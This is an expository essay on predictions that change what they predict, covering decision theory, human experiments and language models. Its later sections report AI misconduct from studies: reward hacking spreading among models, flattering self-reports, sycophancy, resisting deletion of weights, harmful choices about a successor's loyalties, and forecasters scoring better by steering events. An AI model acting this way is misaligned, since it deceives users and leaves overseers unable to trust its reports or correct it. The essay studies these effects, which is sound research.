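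Logical inductors gradually learn what their own probabilities are, even for statements designed to cause trouble. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, illustrates this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will give *this very claim* a probability below 80 per cent. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability is above 80 per cent, which makes the claim false. If you become confident that it is false, your probability is below 80 per cent, which makes it true. Your probability should therefore end up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will find. A logical inductor learns to do this when it faces a series of such claims.

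The same result covers a program that takes the ten exactly when it gives itself less than a 50 per cent chance of doing so. No single forecast is correct for such an agent, but if it faces the choice every day, its probability settles very close to 50 per cent, and no efficient trader can profit from any bias. Its forecasts are accurate over many days, like those of the newspaper that predicts a weekly election. Someone who can read the probability to the last decimal place still knows each day which bill it will take. The shorter account describes a similar gap between the reasoner's present and future selves. If the reasoner could learn today the exact probability it will give such a claim tomorrow, it would know whether the claim will be true, which its future self won't know. It therefore has to base its trust in its future beliefs on approximate probabilities.

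### Actions that never get tested

Good beliefs about oneself don't solve the five-and-ten problem. In *Two Major Obstacles*, Garrabrant imagines a logical inductor whose market contains one very rich trader. This trader bets heavily that the program will get nothing if it takes the ten. The bet moves the market's prices, so the program takes the five. Because the program didn't take the ten, the bet is cancelled. The trader loses nothing and can do the same thing the next day.

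The usual remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the program occasionally takes each action whether or not it looks good. When it takes the ten, it gets $10 and the trader loses money, and before long the program takes the ten nearly every time. But this works only if the program can't predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about what would happen the rest of the time. To guarantee that it can't, Demski and Garrabrant suggest a version of the chicken rule that replaces proof with high confidence, so that the program takes a different action if it is too sure which one it will take.

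Exploration has drawbacks. Some actions are too dangerous to try even once. Exploration also shows the program what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which can differ from what happens when others expect that action. Suppose a predictor has the same beliefs as the program, and the program gets the value of the bill it takes plus $100 times the probability that the predictor gives to its taking the five. A program that nearly always took the five would get about $105 a day, and one that nearly always took the ten would get about $10. But the predictor can't foresee the days of exploration any better than the program can, so on those days its probability is the same whichever bill the program takes. The ten therefore always seems to be worth $5 more, and the program learns to take it.

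*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes another approach and tests it on a choice between two options. The first pays half a dollar. The second pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses the first, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the first option would see that the second was worth a dollar and switch to it. If it knew it would choose the second, it would see that the second was worth nothing and switch to the first. So no agent can both know its choice here and always choose what it knows to be better.

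Their agent faces the offer many times and judges strategies by their records. Each strategy recommends an option and promises a payoff. If a strategy promises more than the agent expects to get, the agent may keep rejecting it only after testing it repeatedly and finding that the results fall short. A strategy that recommends the second option and promises a dollar fails every test, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it. A strategy that recommends the first option and promises half a dollar always keeps its promise. The agent therefore learns to take the first option almost every time. Even when it is nearly sure that it will do so, it has no reason to switch, because it judges the second option by what happened when it took that option.

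Randomness also makes it possible to give a contrarian program a true answer about itself. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described *reflective oracles*, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A program can ask whether its probability of taking the ten is above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program takes the ten half the time, and neither answer is an error. The proof that such oracles exist uses a generalization of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

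*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that learn. It proves that there is a predictor whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents that use the same predictor. Such an agent can treat its own future actions as one more thing to predict. However, it is a model of a reasoner with unlimited computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about an earlier agent based on reflective oracles.

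## Experiments on people whose choices are predicted

An experimenter can observe only one entry in the café customer's response table at a single lunch, but can randomly divide many people into groups, tell some of them a prediction, and compare what the groups do. The prediction must be made before the act and told early enough for people to respond to it, and a comparison group must hear no prediction. The experimenter should also make secret predictions for the comparison group, to find out how often they come true when nobody hears them.

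Even then, the comparison gives only averages. Suppose half the customers order soup when the waiter says "soup", and half also order it when he says "salad". They might all be ignoring him, or half might be doing what he says and half the opposite. To find out which, the experimenter needs more than one response from each person.

Few experiments come close to this standard.

### A duel with a computer that reads brain signals

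A slow change in the brain's electrical activity, called the *readiness potential*, can start more than a second before a voluntary movement. Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that it starts several hundred milliseconds before people report deciding to move. Their finding began a long debate about free will, but it did not show whether people can still cancel the movement after the readiness potential starts.

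Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this with ten people (*PNAS*, 2016). Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, describe the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. The person won a point by pressing a floor button while a light on a screen was green, and lost a point by pressing it after the light turned red. In the first stage, the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers trained a program to recognise a coming movement from scalp electrode recordings. In the next two stages, the program turned the light red when it detected a coming movement.

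Participants won about two thirds of the trials in the first stage, but only about one third in the later stages. In about 20 per cent of the later trials they pressed the button after the light had turned red, and in about 15 per cent they started to move but stopped in time. In the rest, the light turned red and they didn't visibly move.

At least some of those last trials were probably movements that the participants had cancelled early, rather than false alarms. Those trials showed a separate brain signal of preparation for movement, which was absent when the light had turned red at random in the first stage. For comparison, in 40 per cent of the later trials the computer recorded its prediction without changing the light, and many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement. When the light did turn red that early, participants hardly ever moved.

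Blankertz and colleagues therefore put the point of no return at about 200 milliseconds before the muscles become active. After that, people couldn't avoid starting the movement, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the button. *Probing for Intentions* cites an estimate of about 130 milliseconds from an experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett. MacKay distinguished choosing breakfast from a sneeze that has gone too far to stop. In the Blankertz experiment, a button press changed from the first kind of action to the second in a fraction of a second.

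The red light came early enough for people to respond, but seeing it wasn't quite the same as being told a prediction, because it meant that pressing would now lose them a point. That gave them a reason to stop, whatever they believed about their next movement. The light had meant the same in the first stage, when it wasn't based on a prediction. The program also predicted only whether and when a movement would come, not which movement, as *Free Will and Neuroscience* notes.

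Each silent trial continued until the participant pressed the button, so these trials show how early the predictions came, but not how often a predicted movement would have failed to happen if the trial could have ended without a press.

The experiment does show that the early part of the readiness potential doesn't guarantee a movement. The program predicted only that the person would press the button if nothing interrupted, a conditional prediction like the one Watkins offered MacKay. To study predictions that people are told, the researchers could remove the penalty and replace the red light with the words "You are about to press."

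### People who know that an AI has predicted them

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies based on Newcomb's problem, with 1,305 participants. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted that they would take it alone. Participants did not learn the prediction before choosing.

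In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar by taking only box B, compared with 26 of 100 in a group where a random wheel decided what was in the box. In the second study, which had 601 participants, 45.0 per cent of people who simply heard that an AI had predicted their choice took only box B. So did 42.0 per cent of those who first chatted with an AI, which was meant to end the chat by saying that it knew what they would do next, without saying what. In each of two groups with a random generator, 15.3 per cent took only box B.

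The third study asked 303 people about imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will go to interviews elsewhere. You must accept or decline an interview with another company. Across three such situations, people gave up the sure benefit more often when their choice had been predicted, whether by an AI (26.7 per cent of cases) or a human expert (36.6 per cent), than when there was no prediction (10.6 per cent).

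The reason people gave up the dollar is less clear. In the second study, participants thought on average that the AI would be right about 62 per cent of the time. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the prediction would expect 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 from box B alone, and $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14 from both boxes. They would expect more from box B alone only if they thought the AI would be right more than two thirds of the time. People who took one box also gave much the same estimates as people who took both, so confidence in the AI can't be the whole explanation. Belief in free will or determinism had no detectable connection with the choice either.

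Naito and Shirado think that people who took one box tended to see their final choice as tied to what they had expected to do, and so to what the AI had predicted. But some of the participants they quote took only box B because they guessed that the AI would expect them to be cautious and take both boxes, and they wanted to do the opposite. If they had guessed right, box B would have been empty. The proportion who took one box therefore includes people with either reason.

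The fourth study came closer to telling people a prediction. In it, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's supposed prediction after each. The prediction was always "one box" for about half of them and always "both boxes" for the others, so anyone who noticed the pattern could guess the next prediction. The proportion taking one box stayed steady in the first group and fell to 30.6 per cent in the second. Across both groups, the share of predictions that came true rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent.

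Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that box B was always empty in the group where the prediction was always "both boxes", so people who took it alone got nothing and had an ordinary reason to switch.

By the standard for testing told predictions, these studies have good comparison groups but no real predictions, because no AI worked out what anyone would do. They measure the effect of believing that somebody has predicted your choice. That belief can evidently change the choice even if you don't know the prediction.

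### Conforming to a prediction

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, came close to filling in a response table. Their 566 participants played borrowers in a game. An investor could keep 10 units of money or send them to the borrower, who then received 30 and could repay any amount. A program predicted from each borrower's questionnaire answers whether they would repay more than 10.

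Before learning what the program had predicted, each borrower stated how much they would repay if the prediction was "more than 10" and how much if it was "10 or less". The answer for the actual prediction determined the payment. Other borrowers, who were not told about any prediction, repaid 12.15 on average. The table gives the averages for the remaining borrowers, including some whose predictions were based on the judgement of human experts.

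| Source of the prediction | Did the investor know it? | Average repaid if told "more than 10" | Average repaid if told "10 or less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Program | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |

The rows in which the investor didn't know the prediction are the cleaner test, because when the investor did know it, a borrower who heard "10 or less" also learned that the investor had trusted them in spite of it. In those rows, borrowers' choices shifted towards the program's prediction, whether it was high or low. The evidence is weak, though, since each difference from the group that heard nothing is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

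When the investor knew the program's prediction, borrowers told "more than 10" repaid more than 10 on average, and borrowers told "10 or less" repaid 9.13 on average. As a group, the borrowers resemble agent 2 or agent 6, for whom both predictions are self-consistent. Individual borrowers may differ, since many of those told "10 or less" could have repaid more than 10 even though the average was 9.13.

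Bauer and Gill also used a separate survey question to estimate which borrowers were inclined to repay generously. In the groups where the investor knew the program's prediction, generous borrowers who were told "10 or less" repaid 9.49 on average, while similar borrowers who were told nothing repaid 13.73. Less generous borrowers repaid 12.46 if told "more than 10" and 9.41 if told nothing. Predictions that agreed with a borrower's inclination made no significant difference. This suggests that, in this game, a prediction that was correct when kept secret would usually have stayed correct if the borrower had been told it. However, the estimates from the survey question matched what borrowers in the untold group did only 63.4 per cent of the time.

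The borrowers may have treated the prediction as a hint about how much they ought to repay. Their beliefs about what the investor expected moved in the same direction as their repayments, and the effect of telling them the prediction nearly disappeared when the analysis controlled for those beliefs. Asking each person for both answers may also have exaggerated the effect by drawing attention to the difference between the predictions.

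### Defying a prediction

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) knew of no earlier economic study of how people respond to personal AI predictions of their own decisions. Their experiment, reported in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, meets all the requirements for a test. Each of 754 people decided how much of 200 points to give to a stranger. A program trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used facts such as age and income to predict whether each person would give at most 50 points, 51 to 100, or more than 100. It made predictions for everyone, including a comparison group that never saw them.

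People who saw their prediction gave an average of 31.46 per cent of their points, compared with 35.83 per cent in the comparison group. They did not move significantly further outside the predicted range, because someone who gives 60 points instead of 90 still fulfils the prediction "between 51 and 100". Over the whole experiment, 460 of the 754 predictions (61 per cent) came true. The program had correctly predicted 61.7 per cent of earlier decisions, so telling people its predictions did little to reduce their accuracy.

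Gorny and colleagues had expected some people to defy the predictions out of *reactance*, an unpleasant feeling that one's freedom is under threat, which can lead people to do the opposite of what seems required. Among people with above-average scores on a reactance questionnaire, those who saw a prediction did move further below the predicted range, by about 3.6 percentage points. But people could have defied most of the predictions by giving either more or less, and they moved in the direction that left them with more money, so they may have used the prediction partly as an excuse to give less.

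People in another group heard that a human expert had found the program unhelpful and had decided not to show them its prediction. They gave only about 29 per cent, so their giving fell at least as much as that of people who saw a prediction. This makes it harder to conclude that the content of the predictions caused the fall.

Defiance was clearer in a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, which Gorny and colleagues summarise. Participants took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between two card designs. The researchers claimed to have predicted the choices with low, medium or high accuracy. Participants who were told that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those who were told it was low. The predictions weren't genuine, and participants received the same payment whatever they chose. With so little at stake, a slight wish to surprise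 the predictor may be enough to make someone contrapredictive in Scriven's sense.

Similarly, in the four shopping studies of *Reactance to Recommendations*, experts or computer programs gave people unsolicited advice that conflicted with their first impressions, and people deliberately went against it. Unlike a prediction, though, the advice "You should buy this" does not become false when someone buys something else. The advice also opposed people's existing preferences, whereas a good secret prediction usually agrees with them.

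### The missing experiment

These studies don't show how often someone can be told a correct prediction about an ordinary choice. An experiment to find out could use a low-stakes choice, such as soup or salad, and a prediction program with a known track record. The researchers would seal the program's prediction for each participant. They would then randomly divide the participants into three equal groups and tell one group nothing, one "You'll have the soup", and one "You'll have the salad".

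The researchers could avoid lying by restricting the experiment to people about whom two genuine prediction programs disagree, and telling each person one program's prediction. They would also ask afterwards whether the person had believed it, because MacKay's argument depends on the difference between belief and disbelief. If each person made many similar choices, and the researchers randomly chose which program's prediction to share each time, they could start to distinguish people who ignore predictions from people who follow or defy them.

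The researchers could then use the results to make compensated predictions. Suppose 70 per cent of a group order soup if told nothing, so a secret prediction of "soup" would be right 70 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent order soup when told "soup", but 60 per cent order salad when told "salad", the researchers should tell new members of the group "salad" and would expect to be right 60 per cent of the time.

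## A language model that is shown a forecast of its own behaviour

A tester can return a language model to the moment before it read a forecast, which nobody can do with the café customer. A language model is a program that continues text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its *weights*, the numbers set by training. A tester can copy the weights, give every copy the same text except for one sentence, and compare the outputs. This lets the tester measure the model's response table instead of guessing at it.

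### Measuring the table

Suppose a model has *k* possible answers and the tester fixes the sampling so that it picks tokens the same way on every run. Filling in the table then takes *k* + 1 runs, one without a forecast and one with each possible forecast. A travel assistant that must choose a train, a bus or a plane needs four runs. The table shows what two imaginary models might do.

| Sentence added to the request | Model X chooses | Model Y chooses |
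|---|---|---|
| None | Train | Train |
| "You will choose the train" | Bus | Bus |
| "You will choose the bus" | Bus | Plane |
| "You will choose the plane" | Train | Train |

Both models choose the train when they aren't shown a forecast, so "train" is the secret prediction for each. If either model is told that it will choose the train, it chooses something else. Model X chooses the bus when told that it will, so that forecast is self-consistent. Model Y is a contrarian agent, which means that it never makes the choice it is told it will make.

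A tester can sometimes save runs by using each answer as the next forecast. Starting from a forecast of train, Model X answers bus and then bus again, while Model Y answers bus, then plane, then train, which restarts the sequence. If the number of answers is finite and the sampling is fixed, the sequence ends either at a self-consistent forecast or in a loop. A loop doesn't prove that no self-consistent forecast exists, because one of the untried forecasts may be self-consistent.

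The added sentence may affect the model's choice just because it mentions an option, or because the model treats it as the user's wish. A tester who wants to know whether the *forecast* matters therefore needs comparison sentences, such as "Another model will choose the bus." The table also depends on the model's other instructions. Adding "Never do what anyone predicts you will do" might turn model X into a contrarian agent without any change to its weights.

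In ordinary use, chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so each entry in the table becomes a set of frequencies. Measuring these takes many runs, because even in 30 runs an answer with a 50 per cent chance will usually turn up anywhere between 10 and 20 times. The tester can also forecast a probability, for example by trying "0 per cent", "10 per cent" and so on up to "100 per cent" and looking for a figure that matches how often the model then gives the answer. There may be no match if that frequency jumps between one figure and the next.

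Long tasks are harder to test. If a model works for hours on a piece of software, a forecast shown at the start may change an early step and everything that follows from it. The result may also depend on websites, people and other programs that the tester can't reset. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that identical models behaved differently depending on whether they worked alone or with other models. The tester can keep the table manageable by forecasting something coarse, such as whether the model will finish the task, but this leaves out most of what the model does.

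The method doesn't work for open-ended answers because *k* is too large. Nobody can list every essay a model might write, so the tester has to sort essays into a few kinds and forecast the kind. The tester could instead show the model a complete essay and predict that it will write that essay. The model might copy it word for word, which would make the forecast self-consistent but tell the tester little about what the model would otherwise have written.

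### Asking the model instead

If a model could report what it would do, many runs would be unnecessary. The proof-searching programs can work out their own actions from their source code, but *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that a language model can't run itself to see what it would output. When a user named Annie asks how the model would have greeted her if she had said her name was Eliza, the model has to estimate the answer.

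In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models on records of their own behaviour, then asked them to predict their answers to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own answers better than a second model trained on the same data. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this and related work that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are at modelling it, because it has access to its own learned concepts. Lindsey doesn't think the results show that models are aware of their own processing.

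A commenter on the forum post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, which discusses the experiment, suggested a simpler explanation. The training might teach a model to ignore the word "hypothetically", answer the imaginary prompt internally and report a feature of that answer. Someone replied that this could still count as learning about oneself, just as people learn about their values by imagining themselves in a dilemma. Either way, the method can work only for behaviour the model can rehearse before it replies.

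Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know their general tendencies. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, one of which recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user disagreed. They then asked the models to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 would mean that the predictions were no guide to the measured rates.

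| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
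| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The behaviour of other models best predicted how a model would behave, and asking a model about itself was no more predictive than asking it about AI in general. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves. Where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves.

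These findings are compatible with Binder's, because predicting one answer is different from knowing a general tendency. Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama-3.3-70B the same kind of training Binder had used. Its accuracy in predicting single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation for its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

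A model can predict a response table only if it can predict how an added sentence would change its answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In one example, a short misleading statement added to a school arithmetic problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs of GPT-5.5 and all ten runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked, both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

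Training improved this ability in three model families, but Zeng and colleagues did not find that models consistently predicted themselves better than other models could. A stronger model sometimes predicted a weaker one better than the weaker one predicted itself.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared 30 responses to each version of a prompt. The model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Training on such comparisons made models better at predicting the effects of new changes. But as Karvonen and colleagues note, anyone who wants to know the effect of a particular change can make it and run the model. One can find the effect of adding a forecast to a prompt in the same way.

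### When self-prediction changes the behaviour

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposed. All four became better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it. After training, the predictions of one model, Qwen2.5-72B, correlated more strongly with its behaviour before training (0.95) than with its behaviour afterwards (0.85).

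Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The records have to describe the model as it will be after training on them. One approach is to measure the trained model again, train on the new records and repeat. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) says that repeated retraining can approach a stable point under suitable conditions, and applies the idea to language models whose output shapes their later training. Training may also change the model too little to matter. When Zeng and colleagues updated the records during training, they found no significant improvement over the original ones.

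A prediction can also affect behaviour without training, if the model makes it in the same conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that, when the questions were detailed enough, models' self-reports matched their behaviour in the same session about as well as people's stated intentions match what they do. When the two came in separate sessions, the match disappeared for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user too readily, but hardly changed for a measure of honesty.

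In a single session, the model's report is part of the text it continues, so the model has been told a prediction of its own behaviour. The result for sycophancy is what we would expect if making the prediction helped it come true. It isn't conclusive, because using separate sessions also removes everything else the report and the behaviour had in common. An experimenter could test the explanation by inserting a false report into the conversation and seeing whether the model's behaviour followed it.

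### Forecasts from somebody else

No published experiment appears to have compared what a language model does with and without being shown someone else's forecast of its next action. The closest studies add other kinds of information.

In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three commercial models analysed 160 data samples to decide whether a signal could help investors time the market. Each model analysed the same samples with neutral instructions, with an added statement that earlier research indicated a real signal, and with an added statement that timing was very unlikely to work.

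| Model | Found a signal after the sceptical sentence | After neutral instructions | After the optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

A single sentence made a large difference, but it was about the market, and a good researcher should give some weight to earlier findings. An experimenter could measure the effect of a forecast alone by repeating the study with the sentence "You will report a signal", which makes no claim about whether a signal exists.

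*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) studied how eight models responded to other positions on moral questions. The models moved towards positions close to their own. Beyond a certain distance, which varied between models, they still disagreed with a position but did not move towards it. If models treat forecasts the same way, a forecast close to what a model would have done anyway will often come true, and a very different one will not. Such a model would be far from contrarian, but nobody seems to have tested whether models respond to forecasts this way.

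An experimenter should measure the model's actions rather than rely on its account of whether the forecast affected it. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models reported finding a task less unpleasant after using a tool whose description implied relief, although the tool did not change the task.

### Forecasts in training text

Language models learn from text that includes predictions, research papers and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that such writing could be self-fulfilling, because a model that has learned that AI assistants behave badly might behave badly when told that it is one.

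Testing this is much more expensive than adding a sentence to a prompt, because it requires training a second model differently for comparison. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total and showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

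The researchers then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The extra documents described situations like those in some of the questions. The researchers held back a second set of questions to see whether the effects carried over.

| Training text | Harmful choices, situations like those in the documents | Harmful choices, held-back situations |
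|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that predictions of bad behaviour fulfil themselves is mixed. Removing ordinary discussion of AI reduced harmful choices on both sets of questions, but adding documents about bad behaviour increased them by only six points on one set and not at all on the other. A model that picked at random would make the harmful choice half the time, so 51 per cent doesn't show a preference for it. The evidence is much stronger for documents about good behaviour, which reduced harmful choices by more than 30 points even in the held-back situations.

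These models had not yet had the further training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with documents about good behaviour made the harmful choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained with ordinary text. The model trained with documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. In some other versions, with the documents added only near the end of the main training, the harmful effect lasted.

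It is also unclear how long the beneficial effect lasts. Researchers at OpenAI described an experiment in which reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, quickly undid what a model had learned from documents about well-behaved AI. The effect also did not carry over to tasks in which the model acted on its own. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and they trained each version only once.

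Their experiment also doesn't separate the effect of forecasts from the effect of examples. A story in which an AI refuses to deceive its developers gives the model something to imitate, whether or not anyone presents it as a forecast. To separate the two, the researchers would need documents that describe the same behaviour but differ in whether they predict that the model will do it.

Two other studies come closer to this by training models on statements about themselves. The training text in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) contained no preferences, intentions or actions, but models that learned to identify themselves with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), most models that learned to believe they were incapable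 said "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 points more often than models that learned the opposite. So a general description can change particular actions that it never mentions. Training a model to believe it is incapable may even help to make the belief true, at least if we judge capability by how often the model attempts an answer.

### A forecaster with a reason to be wrong

Language models also forecast events in the world, and people may act on those forecasts. This raises the question of how to reward a forecaster whose forecasts have effects. The usual way to reward a forecaster is with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score for stating the probability the forecaster believes.

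One such rule penalizes the square of the error. Suppose a bank has a 60 per cent chance of suffering a run, whatever anyone forecasts. An honest forecast of 60 per cent has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A forecast of 100 per cent has no penalty if the run happens and a penalty of 1 if it doesn't, so its average penalty is higher, at 0.40.

Now suppose that depositors read the forecast, and that the chance of a run is 30 per cent plus half the published figure. A forecast of 60 per cent is self-consistent, because 30 plus half of 60 is 60, and its average penalty is still 0.24. But a forecast of 100 per cent raises the chance of a run to 80 per cent, and its average penalty is only 0.20. The forecaster is therefore penalised less for a forecast that is 20 points too high and makes a run more likely.

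The theory of scoring rules has usually assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event being forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper that makes this assumption explicitly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that without this assumption a proper scoring rule can reward manipulation, and proposed a class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with audits.

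Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast does not get the best score. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistency as we like. But the closer it gets, the more unevenly the rule has to penalize errors. A mistake that costs a human forecaster a few cents near one probability might cost millions of dollars near another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to self-consistency.

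*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways a forecaster could come to steer events without being designed to. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever forecasters score best, which would favour those that make events easier to predict. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can affect what it forecasts.

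### Training for self-consistency

One remedy is to train the forecaster as if its forecast had no effect on the outcome. After each event, training moves the forecast towards what happened, while a *stop-gradient* prevents the forecaster from getting credit for influencing the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a forecaster trained this way can settle only on a self-consistent forecast.

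In the bank example, a forecast of 100 per cent leads to a run 80 per cent of the time, so the training lowers the forecast. A forecast of 80 per cent leads to a run 70 per cent of the time, and a forecast of 70 per cent leads to one 65 per cent of the time. The forecast settles at 60 per cent, although the squared-error rule would give a better score to a forecast of 100 per cent.

A self-consistent forecast can still be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues describe another bank for which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent. If we repeatedly replace the forecast with the chance of a run that it produces, a forecast that starts at 55 per cent falls to 10, while one that starts at 65 per cent rises to 90. The starting point therefore determines whether the bank is probably safe or will probably fail, even though the forecaster isn't trying to cause a run.

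The safeguard can also fail. Treutlein and Hudson point out that if developers try many training methods and keep the one with the best total score, they will favour methods that steer outcomes, even if each method contains a stop-gradient. A model may also learn an aim other than the one its training rewards, and act on that aim in new situations.

Another approach is to ask about each possible reaction separately. *Joint Scoring Rules* observes that a forecast affects events only through how people react to it, so a forecast that takes the reaction as given has no such effect. The forecaster could state the chance of a bank run if the central bank guarantees deposits and the chance if it does not. But the important reactions have to be listed in advance. If the central bank then uses the two figures to decide, the forecaster may gain by misreporting one of them, because only the forecast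 for the option it chooses can be checked.

### Forecasting as if nobody will read it

Oesterheld and colleagues mention a more radical proposal, from 2017 work by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, in which forecasters predict situations they cannot influence. One version hides a random selection of forecasts from everybody and scores the forecaster only on those. This removes the forecaster's incentive to choose its words for their effect on readers, because forecasts that anyone reads are not scored.

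This removes the reward for steering by making the forecast a secret prediction again, so the original difficulty returns. Suppose the bank has a 20 per cent chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. Any announcement alarms some depositors, so if the forecaster correctly reports 20 per cent and a newspaper prints that figure, the chance becomes 30 + 10 = 40 per cent. Like Watkins's conditional about the man's porridge, the statement "If nobody had read this, the chance would have been 20 per cent" is true but of little use to anyone who reads it.

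The method also requires people to leave some forecasts unread, including some that could have prevented a disaster. Hiding a forecast may not remove its influence. If a newspaper normally publishes one every morning, a blank space could alarm depositors as much as a bad forecast. Other forecasters might publish a similar figure, so the event would still depend on what depositors had read.

### What an evaluation predicts

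Developers test a model partly to find out how it will behave when people use it. If it deceives the user in 4 per cent of test cases, that figure serves as a forecast. A model with web access could later find the published results during a task, and its successors may learn from them in training. The figure may not hold for a model that has seen it, because it was measured on one that hadn't.

Models can change considerably as they read. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7 per cent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Models' choices of tools changed in line with their stated beliefs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* studied models that cheat on their tasks to get a better grade, and found that one approving label from an automated check was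 enough for cheating to spread through a group. The paper recommends letting models see one another's graded work during evaluations, because testing a model on its own misses this effect. These results show why testers shouldn't assume that a forecast of a model's behaviour would have no effect on it, although neither study tested such a forecast.

Testers could check whether a forecast changes a model's behaviour by repeating the evaluation with the original result in the prompt. Suppose the model deceives users in 4 per cent of cases when it sees no figure, and seeing a figure raises that rate by half the figure shown. Showing it "4 per cent" then raises the rate to 6 per cent, while showing it "8 per cent" raises the rate to 8 per cent. Publishing 8 per cent would be accurate for models that read the report, but it would make them deceive users twice as often as if they had seen no figure.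 The testers might do better to publish the 4 per cent figure, state that it applies only to a model that hasn't seen the result, and try to prevent the model from seeing the report.
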